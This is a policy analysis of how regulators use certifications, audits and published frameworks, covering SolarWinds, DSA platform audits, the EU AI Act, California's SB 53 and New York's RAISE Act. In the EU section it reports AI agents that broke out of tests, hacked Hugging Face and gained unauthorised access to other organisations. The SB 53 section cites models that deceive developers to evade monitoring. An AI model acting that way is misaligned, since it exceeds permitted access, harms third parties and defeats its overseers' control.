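A month later, Judge Paul Engelmayer rejected it, holding that the law covers the controls a company uses to record and reconcile its financial transactions, not every system that protects its property. *Court Dismisses Most of SEC's Claims Against SolarWinds* (Downes, Friedlander and Prager, 2024) quotes his examples of what the SEC's reading would have let it regulate, including padlocks on storage sheds and background checks on night guards. His ruling does not bind other courts, but it makes it hard to argue that the existing law on accounting controls covers a company's other safeguards. Anyone who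 wants auditors to test those would probably need a new law.

The judge also dismissed a claim that SolarWinds had poor procedures for passing information about incidents to the managers who decide what to disclose. The SEC had pointed to two incidents that staff misclassified, but he found that two errors do not show a systemic fault.

The judge let only some of the claims about misleading statements proceed. He found SolarWinds' praise of its own security in blog posts, podcasts and press releases too vague for an investor to rely on. But he let the SEC proceed over a "Security Statement" on the company's website, after examining its passages on access and passwords. The SEC alleged that SolarWinds gave employees administrator rights almost indiscriminately, and that the password to one of its servers, "solarwinds123", was publicly available.

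So the vague boasts were safe, and only the text with checkable details left the company exposed. The lender's lawyer would conclude that it is safer to be vague. But the judge did not endorse boilerplate. He approved the risk warnings in the company's SEC filings partly because they described its own risks in stark terms. He also justified some vagueness on a ground that has no equivalent in financial reporting, that a very specific account of a weakness can help attackers. A confidential filing, such as New York's, would avoid that problem, as would a report by an auditor who sees the details and publishes only a conclusion.

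No court decided whether the Security Statement was true. In 2025 the SEC acknowledged, in a joint statement of undisputed facts, that SolarWinds had used role-based access and enforced password complexity during the period. *SolarWinds Dismissed* (Tannenbaum and Rudawski, 2025) reports that the two sides announced a settlement in principle that July, but it never materialised. On 20 November 2025 the SEC dropped the case permanently, and the only condition was a waiver of claims against the government. The SEC's official notice, *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), attributes the decision to the agency's discretion and says it does not necessarily reflect the SEC's position on any other case.

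The SEC spent two years in court over what a company had actually done about passwords several years earlier. If an auditor had tested the passwords at the time, there would have been a dated record of the results.

### The UK: the board declares

Provision 29 of the UK Corporate Governance Code requires the board to declare in the annual report whether the company's material controls were effective on the balance sheet date. The board must also describe any that were not effective and what the company is doing about them. The requirement applies to financial years that begin on or after 1 January 2026 and covers operational and compliance controls as well as financial ones. Guidance from the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which writes the Code, gives controls over cybersecurity and new technologies such as AI as possible examples of material controls.

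The board decides which controls are material, and no auditor has to attest to the declaration. Listed companies follow the Code, which is not a statute, on a "comply or explain" basis, so a board may decline to make the declaration if it gives its reasons.

The collapse of Carillion, a large construction contractor, in 2018 prompted calls for a British version of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. When the UK government consulted on reform in 2021, one option was to require auditor attestation. The government preferred a statement by directors and wanted to leave most decisions about outside assurance to audit committees and shareholders. The cost of the American system was a major reason. In 2022 the government decided to act through the Code instead of legislation, and the FRC adopted the new provision in January 2024.

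If the invented lender were listed in London, it would probably never disclose the gap. The team closed it on 30 November, a month before the balance sheet date, and the board might not have counted email sign-in as a material control. New York's rule is stricter on both points, because it covers the whole year and the regulator wrote the list of required controls.

Companies with a December year-end will publish their first declarations in 2027, so there is no evidence yet of Provision 29's effects. The closest precedent is American companies exempt from the auditor's attestation, many of which report ineffective controls year after year.

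### What a signature can do without a test

A signed certification works best on problems that someone in the company already knows about. Without one, the lender's security chief might have told nobody about the email accounts. Because both executives must personally sign a certification due in April, the security chief has a reason to tell the chief executive about the accounts, and the chief executive has a reason to pay for the repair. Neither could later claim that the accounts were someone else's responsibility.

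The pressure depends on the chance that someone will check. Suppose the repair costs $400,000, the penalty for a false certificate would be $3 million, and there is a 5 per cent chance in any year that a breach brings the gap to light. The expected penalty is:

0.05 × $3 million = $150,000

A company that considered nothing else would leave the gap open. If the regulator examined enough companies to raise the chance of a penalty to 20 per cent, the expected penalty would be $600,000, more than the repair would cost. This calculation leaves out the cost of the breach and the signer's fear of personal liability, which may matter more than the fine. NYDFS examines companies, and the 2023 amendment requires the largest to have their cybersecurity programmes independently audited, although internal auditors may do this.

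A signed certification helps much less with faults that nobody has noticed. First Unum had a second incident after it introduced multi-factor authentication. According to Linklaters, a configuration error let people sign in without it from a wider range of internet addresses than the company intended, and First Unum had again certified that it complied. An executive who had read every company policy could have signed that certification in good faith, but a tester who tried to sign in from one of the unintended addresses would have found the error.

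Annual certification has also not ensured that companies do the required work well. In September 2026 NYDFS published guidance on risk assessments, which are supposed to determine the safeguards a company chooses. Mondaq's *New York State Department Of Financial Services Issues New Guidance* reports that the agency's examinations and investigations kept finding the same weaknesses. Companies had out-of-date lists of their systems, and some had assessments with no visible effect on their controls or spending. The guidance doesn't give the share of companies with these faults, and examiners may focus on the worst companies. Still, if a company completes an assessment and then ignores it, its safeguards change little, yet its executives may well believe they can sign the certification.

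NYDFS seems to recognise that a signed certification is not enough once a company has given it reason for doubt. It required First Unum and Paul Revere, and separately Healthplex, to hire outside auditors to check their multi-factor authentication, in each case only after customers' data had been exposed.

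## The European Union: audited online platforms and unaudited AI models

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 requires the largest online platforms to pay for an outside audit every year, whether or not there has been a breach. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the DSA. It also enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, but those rules do not require a yearly audit.

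### The yearly audit cycle

The DSA's audit duty applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. There were 25 of them in 2025, including Facebook, Amazon and Wikipedia. Each goes through five steps, and Article 37, which Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces, governs the last three:

1. The platform assesses the "systemic risks" of its service every year, and before it launches any feature likely to have a critical effect on them. They include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights or elections.
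2. It takes measures against those risks, which must be "reasonable, proportionate and effective".
3. It hires an independent auditor and gives the auditor access to its data and premises.
4. The auditor concludes "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" on each obligation, gives an overall opinion, and recommends improvements wherever the answer is not simply "positive".
5. Within a month, the platform adopts a report on how it will carry out the recommendations. It may refuse one, but it must give its reasons and describe any alternative measures.

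The platform must publish the audit report within three months, according to the EU's legal database, EUR-Lex, though it may remove confidential details. The audit covers risk management and dozens of narrower duties, such as explaining to users why the platform removed their posts.

Audit firms may not sell related services to the platform in the year before or after the audit, or charge a fee that depends on the result. The platform must change firms after ten consecutive years. But the platform picks and pays its auditor, and the DSA created no equivalent of the PCAOB to inspect the auditors' work. Zornetta (2026) nevertheless counts these audits among the Act's most significant innovations, because readers cannot otherwise rely on what platforms publish about themselves.

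### Reasonable assurance, measured by the platform's own benchmarks

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) requires auditors of online platforms to reach reasonable assurance. For every obligation, they must test the platform's internal controls and analyse other evidence of compliance. They have to run further tests, for example on an algorithm in a simulated environment, only if they have reasonable doubts or judge the tests necessary. They must also assess whether the platform's measures against systemic risks are reasonable, proportionate and effective, partly by comparing each risk before and after the measures.

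That would put the DSA on the highest of the five steps of obligation. However, the regulation lets the platform influence the standard. Before the audit starts, the platform sends the auditor the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance, and the auditor bases the audit criteria on them. If the platform meets its benchmark but the auditor criticizes the benchmark, the conclusion should be "positive with comments". Section 404 audits, by contrast, start from an outside framework.

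A single "negative" conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, much as one material weakness does under section 404.

### Two rounds of results

Platforms published the first audit reports in November 2024. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares them with the second round. KPMG, an accounting firm, audits TikTok and so has an interest in the subject.

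| | First round, 2024 | Second round, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services with a published audit | 19 | 23 |
| Overall opinion negative | 84% | 83% |
| Conclusions on single obligations: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

*From regulation to reality*, a Compact article that draws on work with most of the platforms, counts 18 negative reports out of 19 in the first round. KPMG's figure of 84 per cent is equivalent to 16 of 19. The two sources may have treated reports without an overall opinion differently.

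The overall opinion tells a reader little, because one failure decides it. Suppose a platform has 60 obligations and a 6 per cent chance of failing each, independently of the others. The chance of failing none is:

0.94^60 ≈ 0.02

If failures on different obligations were independent, only about one platform in fifty would avoid a negative opinion. In practice failures cluster, and Snapchat and the adult site Stripchat had none in 2025. The conclusions on individual obligations are still much more informative than the overall opinion.

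Some audit results improved sharply between 2024 and 2025. Between 13 and 25 per cent of conclusions on the transparency of recommender systems, the algorithms that choose what users see, were negative in 2024, and none were in 2025. Negative conclusions on manipulative design fell from about 26 to 5 per cent. But the share of platforms that failed to properly notify people of decisions about content they had reported rose from 15 to 43 per cent. KPMG found little evidence that the platforms' quick fixes to content moderation would last. The groups of services audited in the two years also differ slightly, because four services had their first audit in 2025.

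The auditors' recommendations included automating these notices, using standard templates to explain removals, and improving age checks on adult sites and marketplaces. Platforms have adopted some recommendations. Google's *DSA Audit Report* (2025) has a category for failures the company fixed during the audited period or in line with its implementation report. KPMG compared only the audit reports, not the platforms' replies, so its figures don't show how many recommendations platforms refused.

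### Obligations without an opinion

The shares in the table exclude obligations on which the auditor reached no conclusion, including some of the most important. Holznagel (2025) read most of the first audit reports for *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, written for the DSA Observatory, a research project on the Act. The accounting firm EY reached no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook, including those on assessing and reducing systemic risks. KPMG reached no conclusion on six provisions for TikTok.

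Both firms explained that the Commission was investigating those matters and that its evidence might contradict the auditor's conclusions. Holznagel replies that nothing in Article 37 explicitly lets an auditor skip an obligation because a regulator is investigating it, and that an audit would be most useful for these obligations. The auditors themselves said the platforms had cooperated fully, and the platforms could have removed sensitive details from the published version.

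Article 37 gives the auditors some support, since it allows for an auditor who cannot express an opinion and requires an explanation. But an investigation need not stop an audit. In the first round of audits, FTI Consulting examined X's risk assessments while the Commission was investigating them, and reported that it had seen no evidence that X had carried them out in "a robust and effective way".

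The audits still had gaps in 2025. Auditors again reached no conclusion on many of Facebook's and Instagram's obligations, and this time gave no overall opinion. The auditor of the fashion retailer Zalando cited insufficient evidence where it reached no conclusion. On the duty to reduce systemic risks, auditors rated 30 per cent of services "positive", 43 per cent "positive with comments" and 9 per cent "negative", and could not reach a conclusion for 17 per cent. Most of the Commission's requests for information under the DSA have concerned this duty and the risk assessment behind it.

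### X's audit and X's fine

FTI found many failings at X in 2024. In the second round, X received no negative conclusion on any obligation, but its auditor still gave a negative overall opinion because of the number of open Commission investigations. Under the delegated regulation, however, the overall opinion depends only on the conclusions about each obligation. The file name of X's implementation report (X, 2025) suggests that X had switched to another accounting firm, BDO, so a change of auditor could explain some of the improvement.

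In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the DSA. According to KPMG, one reason was that X's public archive of advertisements lacked essential data and was hard to access. A few months earlier, X's auditor had reported no breach of the archive rules.

This doesn't prove the auditor was wrong, because a Commission case can concern conduct from before the audited period, and X may have fixed some faults in between. But the fine would have surprised a reader who relied only on the 2025 conclusions, though not one who had read FTI's report from a year earlier.

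### What counts as "reasonable"

The auditors' hardest task is to judge measures against systemic risks, because the law gives them adjectives to work with and no figures.

In an invented example, a video platform finds that its recommendations show teenagers 5 million extreme dieting videos a month. It changes the algorithm, and the number falls by 12 per cent, to 4.4 million, exceeding the platform's own benchmark of 10 per cent. Its engineers have also tried a stronger change that would cut the number to 2 million, but teenagers would then spend 3 per cent less time on the service.

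An auditor can verify the 12 per cent figure by counting views, but has to decide whether it is enough. An auditor who accepts the platform's benchmark would conclude "positive", one who criticises it would conclude "positive with comments", and one who thinks the law requires the stronger change could conclude "negative". The Commission's rules give some support to each conclusion. If the auditor recommends the stronger change, the platform can refuse, give the lost viewing time as its reason and offer a reminder to take a break instead. The Commission could then open a case, but the auditor has no further power.

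In practice, auditors have mostly avoided the question. Holznagel found that EY's criteria for Facebook repeated the wording of the DSA and added Facebook's own definitions where they existed. For complaints, Facebook defined "without undue delay" as 72 hours. It counted users as "frequently" posting illegal content once they had broken the rules seven times in a year, and then blocked them for 24 hours. Under its contract with Meta, Facebook's owner, EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation.

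The DSA gives users the right to a feed that isn't based on profiling. Campaign groups complained that Facebook's version did not stay switched on. EY did not mention the problem, and Holznagel suspects this was because EY had never worked out what the right requires. EY and KPMG also declined to give any assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring" of algorithms. On YouTube's risk assessment, EY seems to have checked the procedure without reaching its own view of the risks.

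Researchers have started to propose better criteria. *Click, Branch, Audit* (2026), for example, provides decision trees for judging effects on fundamental rights. It says that methods for assessing systemic risks under the DSA are missing, and argues that without shared standards, the credibility of the audits depends on transparent, evidence-based methods.

The auditors mainly reply that the law is unclear and the Commission should clarify it. KPMG attributes the many "positive with comments" conclusions on systemic risks to the "broad and subjective interpretation" of the rules, and wants more guidance. Compact notes that platforms can decide what terms such as "user friendly" mean, and that the Commission did not finish its rules for auditors until the first audited year had begun.

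The delegated regulation supports the auditors more than Holznagel acknowledges, since it bases the audit criteria on the platform's benchmarks. He reads "benchmarks" as units of measurement, because an auditor who adopts the platform's interpretation of the law is no longer checking compliance with the law. His reading fits the purpose of Article 37 better, although it means that two auditors could reach different verdicts on the same platform, which he accepts. Vague wording does not explain why auditors tested so little, since FTI ran readability tests on X's terms and conditions under the same law.

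The audits made the benchmarks public, so campaigners and regulators can now argue about whether seven violations a year is a sensible limit. Previously, only Facebook knew the number.

### Changes in how platforms work

Compact reports that boards pay more attention to compliance, that platforms have hired compliance staff, and that some have slowed or postponed launches of new features. The postponed launches are the best evidence here that platforms changed their methods, but the article names no product and attributes the delays to several EU laws. KPMG reports that several platforms stopped showing advertisements to minors to make sure they complied with the ban on profiling them. This was a real change, though auditors can check compliance with a ban much more easily than with a duty to be reasonable.

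No platform's controls over its recommender systems were yet good enough for its auditor to rely on alone, so auditors also had to check compliance directly.

The clearest changes followed action by the Commission itself. TikTok withdrew a programme that rewarded people for using its Lite app, and LinkedIn stopped letting advertisers target users using sensitive personal data. Both made binding commitments after the Commission requested information and opened a case.

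### The AI Act and its Code of Practice

The AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". It presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the US state laws. Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, to assess and reduce systemic risks, to report serious incidents, and to protect the model against theft. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the Commission's list of those risks includes chemical and biological incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

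These duties are about as vague as the DSA's. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, fills in the detail. Companies sign it voluntarily and can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while others must show this in another way. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed. The Code's Safety and Security chapter, for the most capable models, commits a signatory to several documents and checks:

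- **A framework.** The company sets out how it will assess each systemic risk, defines measurable risk tiers, mainly by what a model can do, and describes the safeguards it expects to need at each tier. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, receives the full text.
- **A model report.** When it releases a model, the company sends the AI Office its test results, its safeguards and its reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable.
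- **External evaluators.** Independent specialists must also test the model for each systemic risk. The company may do without them if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed. It may also do without them if it searched early and found nobody qualified, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty.
- **A yearly review.** At least every twelve months, the company itself reviews whether its framework is still adequate and whether it has followed it.

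| | Large platforms under the DSA | AI developers under the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Who fills in the vague legal terms | Mostly the platform, through its benchmarks | The developer, through its risk tiers |
| Who checks compliance every year | An independent auditor | The developer |
| Who tests the product from outside | The auditor, if it has doubts | External evaluators, with exceptions |
| What the public sees | A conclusion on each obligation | Summaries, where they help to assess or reduce the risks |

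Like American mine inspectors, external evaluators examine the hazard itself, although the developer hires them. They might measure how much a model helps a beginner plan a cyberattack, but they don't check whether staff followed the framework during the year or whether the barriers around a model under test would hold. An auditor could check both, which is the aim of Illinois's new audit requirement, but nobody has settled the criteria for AI safety controls. An auditor asked whether a developer's remaining risk is "acceptable" would have the same difficulty EY had with "reasonable", and the easiest solution would again be to adopt the company's own definition.

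### The Commission's new powers

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to act against developers of general-purpose models. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the Commission can demand documents and, if these are insufficient, evaluate the model. It can also restrict a model's availability and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that a panel of 60 independent experts supports the Commission's AI Office.

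The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August, on the 29th according to Mondaq, or the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. One set went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data. The other covered security, outside evaluations and how developers monitor their models after release.

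Two incidents made questions about AI safety urgent. In July, OpenAI agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during tests. In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, disclosed that the Commission had sent requests to both companies. The AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a broadcaster's report.

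Some lawyers argue that the AI Act does not cover these incidents, because it applies only to models on the market and both incidents happened during tests. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they take effect if a model escapes from the test and affects the EU market, which the official said happened with Hugging Face. On that reading, a developer's controls over its tests would matter legally only after they had failed. An annual audit would check them before any failure.

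The Commission doesn't intend to rely only on what developers tell it. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported in September that the Commission was building its own secure facilities to test the most advanced models. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* cites Bloomberg's sources as saying that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could start in December or January. The Commission replied that it had only sent requests and was assessing the answers.

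The European Commission's record under the DSA suggests that a decision could take years. By January 2026 it had sent platforms 58 requests for information, which led to 15 investigations. It had concluded three of them, and only the one into X ended in a fine.

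## California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act: published AI safety frameworks

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. New York's RAISE Act will require much the same from 1 January 2027. These requirements are mandatory, unlike the EU's Code of Practice, which a developer can decline to sign if it shows in some other way that it complies with the AI Act. Both states let developers decide what to commit to in their frameworks.

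Both laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in any later fine-tuning. Most of the duties fall on "large" developers, those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. The laws concern only catastrophic risks, meaning foreseeable and material risks that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

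### What the framework must describe

The text of SB 53, which an archive of AI laws reproduces in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to describe how it "approaches" ten matters:

1. building national and international standards and industry best practice into the framework
2. setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing models against them
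3. applying safeguards based on those assessments
4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company
5. using outside parties to assess the risks and the safeguards
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new report
7. protecting unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft or tampering
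8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
9. governing the company so that staff carry out these processes
10. managing catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models, including models that get round oversight

Most of this list overlaps with the COSO framework, which also covers risk assessment, individual safeguards, direction from the top and regular review. But COSO is a standard for judging whether controls are effective, while SB 53 asks only for a description. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a September staff analysis of the bill, explains that it sets no particular standards and "simply requires developers to explain whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. For the fifth item, a developer could apparently write that it seldom uses outside parties. However, the law defines a framework as protocols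 to "manage, assess, and mitigate" catastrophic risks, so a document stating that the developer has no safeguards would probably not qualify.

A large developer must also publish a transparency report whenever it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report summarises the risk assessments and their results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps the company took to follow its framework. Developers may include this information in the system card, a technical document that many already publish with a new model.

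### "Implement" and "comply with"

SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. The duties to implement and comply go further than the supply-chain laws. An AI developer that stops running a test it promised in its framework has broken the law, while a retailer covered by California's supply-chain law can stop auditing its suppliers and update its website to say so.

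Only the Attorney General can seek penalties, which are up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if a large developer fails to publish or submit a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a forbidden false statement or fails to comply with its own framework. For the smallest company that counts as large, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. Such a company would save money by skipping a promised test that cost $3 million, even if it were certain to pay the maximum penalty, though it might lose customers or staff. The Act has no rule for counting violations, so a company that skipped the test on three models might owe one penalty or three.

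No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about the catastrophic risks of its models or how it manages them. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they are following their frameworks. Both bans exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A company that honestly misread its own framework could use this exemption to answer a charge of misleading the public, but the text offers no similar defence to a charge of not following the framework.

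The penalty clause applies only to large developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must publish a shorter transparency report and report incidents, but the Act sets no civil penalty for failing to do so.

### What the state learns in private

Developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The Act counts four kinds of incident:

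- theft of, tampering with or other unauthorised access to model weights that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour

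A model that breaks out of a test and hacks another company, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, might therefore not count if nobody is hurt and the damage is below $1 billion, unless it also deceived its developer in that way.

AI developers' incident reports are exempt from California's public-records law. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish a yearly summary of the reports, but it will anonymize and combine the information. Readers will not learn which developer had which incident, so they will not be able to use the summary to compare developers as investors compare mines by their citations.

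The developer also sends the office summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, either every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that it chooses. These summaries matter because the transparency reports cover only released models, and a company may use a model for months before releasing it. The summaries are also confidential.

Employees are the most likely to notice that a company is ignoring its framework. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a violation of the Act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it, and share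 the reports every quarter with directors and officers, except those a report accuses. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway.

This protection covers only some of the people who would know about these incidents. An engineer who trains models but is not responsible for handling such incidents would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The protection also excludes contractors, whom an earlier version of the bill covered.

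### New York's version

When Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, he called it a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York followed the blueprint closely. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed the amendment containing them on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note from the law firm Wiley. The amendment, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeals the original article and replaces it with one that repeats most of California's text. The main differences are these:

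| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| The framework | "Describes how" the developer "approaches" ten matters | "Describes in detail how" it "handles" the same ten |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has facts to reasonably believe, that one has occurred |
| Schedule for internal-use summaries | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the developer chooses | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the state agrees to |
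| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first, $3 million for each later one |
| Whistleblower rules | Yes | None in the Act |
| Registration | None | A statement of ownership and contacts every two years, with a share of the state's costs |

New York also exempts universities doing academic research, and covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state.

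The RAISE Act's words "in detail" may prove to be the most useful difference between the two laws. A framework that promises "appropriate testing" describes an approach, but hardly in detail. A New York court could therefore find a vague framework unlawful in itself, whereas California's Attorney General would have to rely on a general requirement that documents be "compliant".

New York has also created a permanent office to administer the Act within the Department of Financial Services (NYDFS), which already requires bank executives to sign a statement about their cybersecurity each year. The office can write rules to implement the Act and consider further reporting or publication requirements. NYDFS might try to use that power to ask AI developers for a similar statement, but a requirement to hire an auditor would be much harder to describe as reporting.

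### Both laws on the five steps

Both laws belong on the second of the five steps of obligation, "describe and comply". Neither requires an executive to sign a statement that the company followed its framework. The transparency report comes closest to this, because it must summarise steps taken to fulfil the framework and the company can be penalised if the summary is misleading. But summarising those steps is not the same as stating that the company did everything it had promised.

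US meat plants must also follow safety plans they write themselves, but government inspectors visit them. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act provides for inspections or audits of AI developers, so broken promises will come to light mainly through employees, incidents and outsiders who read the developers' documents closely.

### The signature and the audit that California gave up

In 2024, California's legislature had passed a much stronger bill, SB 1047, by the same senator, Scott Wiener. It would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing mass casualties or similar harm. The text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) also contains most of what SB 53 lacks.

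Under SB 1047, the chief technology officer or someone more senior would have signed a statement each year that the company complied. The statement had to describe how the officer had verified compliance, including the documents reviewed and tests performed, and assess the risk that following the safety protocol "may be insufficient" to prevent severe harm. Companies would therefore have had to evaluate whether their controls were well designed, which they can avoid if they only have to confirm that they kept their promises. An earlier version, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1047*, required a certification of compliance under penalty of perjury.

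SB 1047 would also have required developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2026. The auditor would have reported on compliance, named any violations and given "a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls". The developer would have published the report with sensitive parts removed, and the Attorney General could have read the full version. A state agency would have written rules for the audits, and auditors who knowingly misrepresented the facts would have faced penalties. The bill would therefore have reached the third and fourth steps. It would have partly reached the fifth, because developers had to take "reasonable care" and an auditor checking compliance would have had to judge whether their safeguards were reasonable.

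The penalties were also larger. If a violation caused death, injury, theft or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could have sought up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30 per cent for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the first penalty could have reached $10 million.

Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing that it could give the public "a false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, and smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether companies used a model in high-risk settings, and he wanted rules based on evidence. He mentions neither the audit nor the signed statement in the long passage of his veto message that the Assembly committee quotes. His complaint about coverage applies at least as well to SB 53, which he signed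 a year later and which also covers only the largest models.

### How the audits disappeared from SB 53 and RAISE

Audits returned briefly in July 2025, when the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed adding them to SB 53. The committee's hearing analysis, *SB 53* (2025), explains that outside auditors would have checked each year whether developers were complying with their own safety protocols. The requirement would not have started until 2030, to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow.

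The committee relied on a report by experts whom Newsom had appointed after his veto. The experts argued that transparency is valuable but limited by what developers know, and that outside assessment brings more people, more kinds of expertise and independence from the company. These are good reasons to let many outsiders test the models, but they are less direct support for a yearly audit of a company's compliance with its own document, because the auditor could give a clean report to a developer that had promised very little.

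The audit requirement was gone from SB 53 by September. The later committee analysis lists its removal first among the changes made "to address opposition concerns". Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill, and three more opposed it unless amended. Anthropic supported it. The committee does not record who objected to the audit or why. Its cost, the shortage of auditors and the loss of control may each have played a part.

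Other parts of the bill shrank at the same time:

- The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million.
- The revenue threshold for a large developer rose from $100 million to $500 million.
- Assessments of internal use, which developers would have published, became confidential.
- The theft of model weights no longer counted as an incident unless someone died or was injured.

The July text would also have required developers to describe their procedures "in specific detail" and to disclose how far outsiders could reproduce their assessments, but the enacted law requires neither.

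The history of New York's audit requirement is harder to trace. In July 2025 the committee called third-party audits arguably the most significant difference between RAISE and SB 53, but it cited the "A" version of the New York bill, and the legislature passed the "B" version. The Act as amended in 2026 does not require audits. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes this as bringing them closer to SB 53's. Once California had settled for weaker requirements, New York had a reason to do the same, because developers could then follow nearly the same rules in both states. Illinois later required audits.

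### A standard that the developer can rewrite

Each developer writes the framework it must comply with and can change it. SB 53 requires the developer to review the framework at least once a year and, after a material change, to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. SB 53 sets no test for the justification, and no official has to approve it.

In a hypothetical example, a company promises in its framework that "an outside laboratory will test every model that reaches our high biology tier". In late May a new model reaches the tier, and the laboratory needs six weeks to test it. On 1 June the company changes "an outside laboratory" to "qualified experts" and has its own biologists do the tests. It releases the model on 10 June and publishes the new wording on 1 July, explaining that its staff now have the necessary skills.

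The Attorney General could argue that the law binds a company to the framework it has published, so the old promise still applied on 10 June. The company could reply that the 30-day period would be pointless if a change had no effect until publication. No court has ruled on the question. If the company had published the change on 1 June, it could have released the model without the outside test and without this dispute.

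There are good reasons to allow such changes. Developers learn which tests are useless, and a rule that froze their frameworks would preserve the mistakes made in 2025. A company that can never withdraw a promise will make fewer promises. But the law treats a change that weakens a safeguard the same as one that improves it.

### Anthropic withdraws a pledge

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was among the best-known voluntary frameworks, and it included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic rewrote the policy and removed the pledge. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that a developer that stops alone lets rivals, possibly less careful ones, move ahead and loses its influence over how the technology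 develops.

The argument has some force, because one company's pause would do little to reduce the risk if the others carried on. But that was just as true when Anthropic made the pledge, and a promise to stop is valuable mainly when stopping is expensive. The new policy is built around published safety roadmaps and risk reports, so Anthropic added descriptions of what it does and plans to do, and withdrew a commitment that could have cost it money.

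SB 53 did not prevent Anthropic from withdrawing a promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy. A developer that withdraws a promise only has to publish the change and justify it. Even that requirement may not have applied, because Anthropic had issued a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and treated the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. The Act allows a company to put its modest promises in the binding document and its ambitious ones elsewhere, although the ban on misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk covers both.

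Anthropic attributed the withdrawal to competition, and it had supported SB 53. A binding promise is riskier to make than a voluntary one, so the law may make developers more cautious about what they promise, but one rewritten policy isn't enough evidence to tell whether it has.

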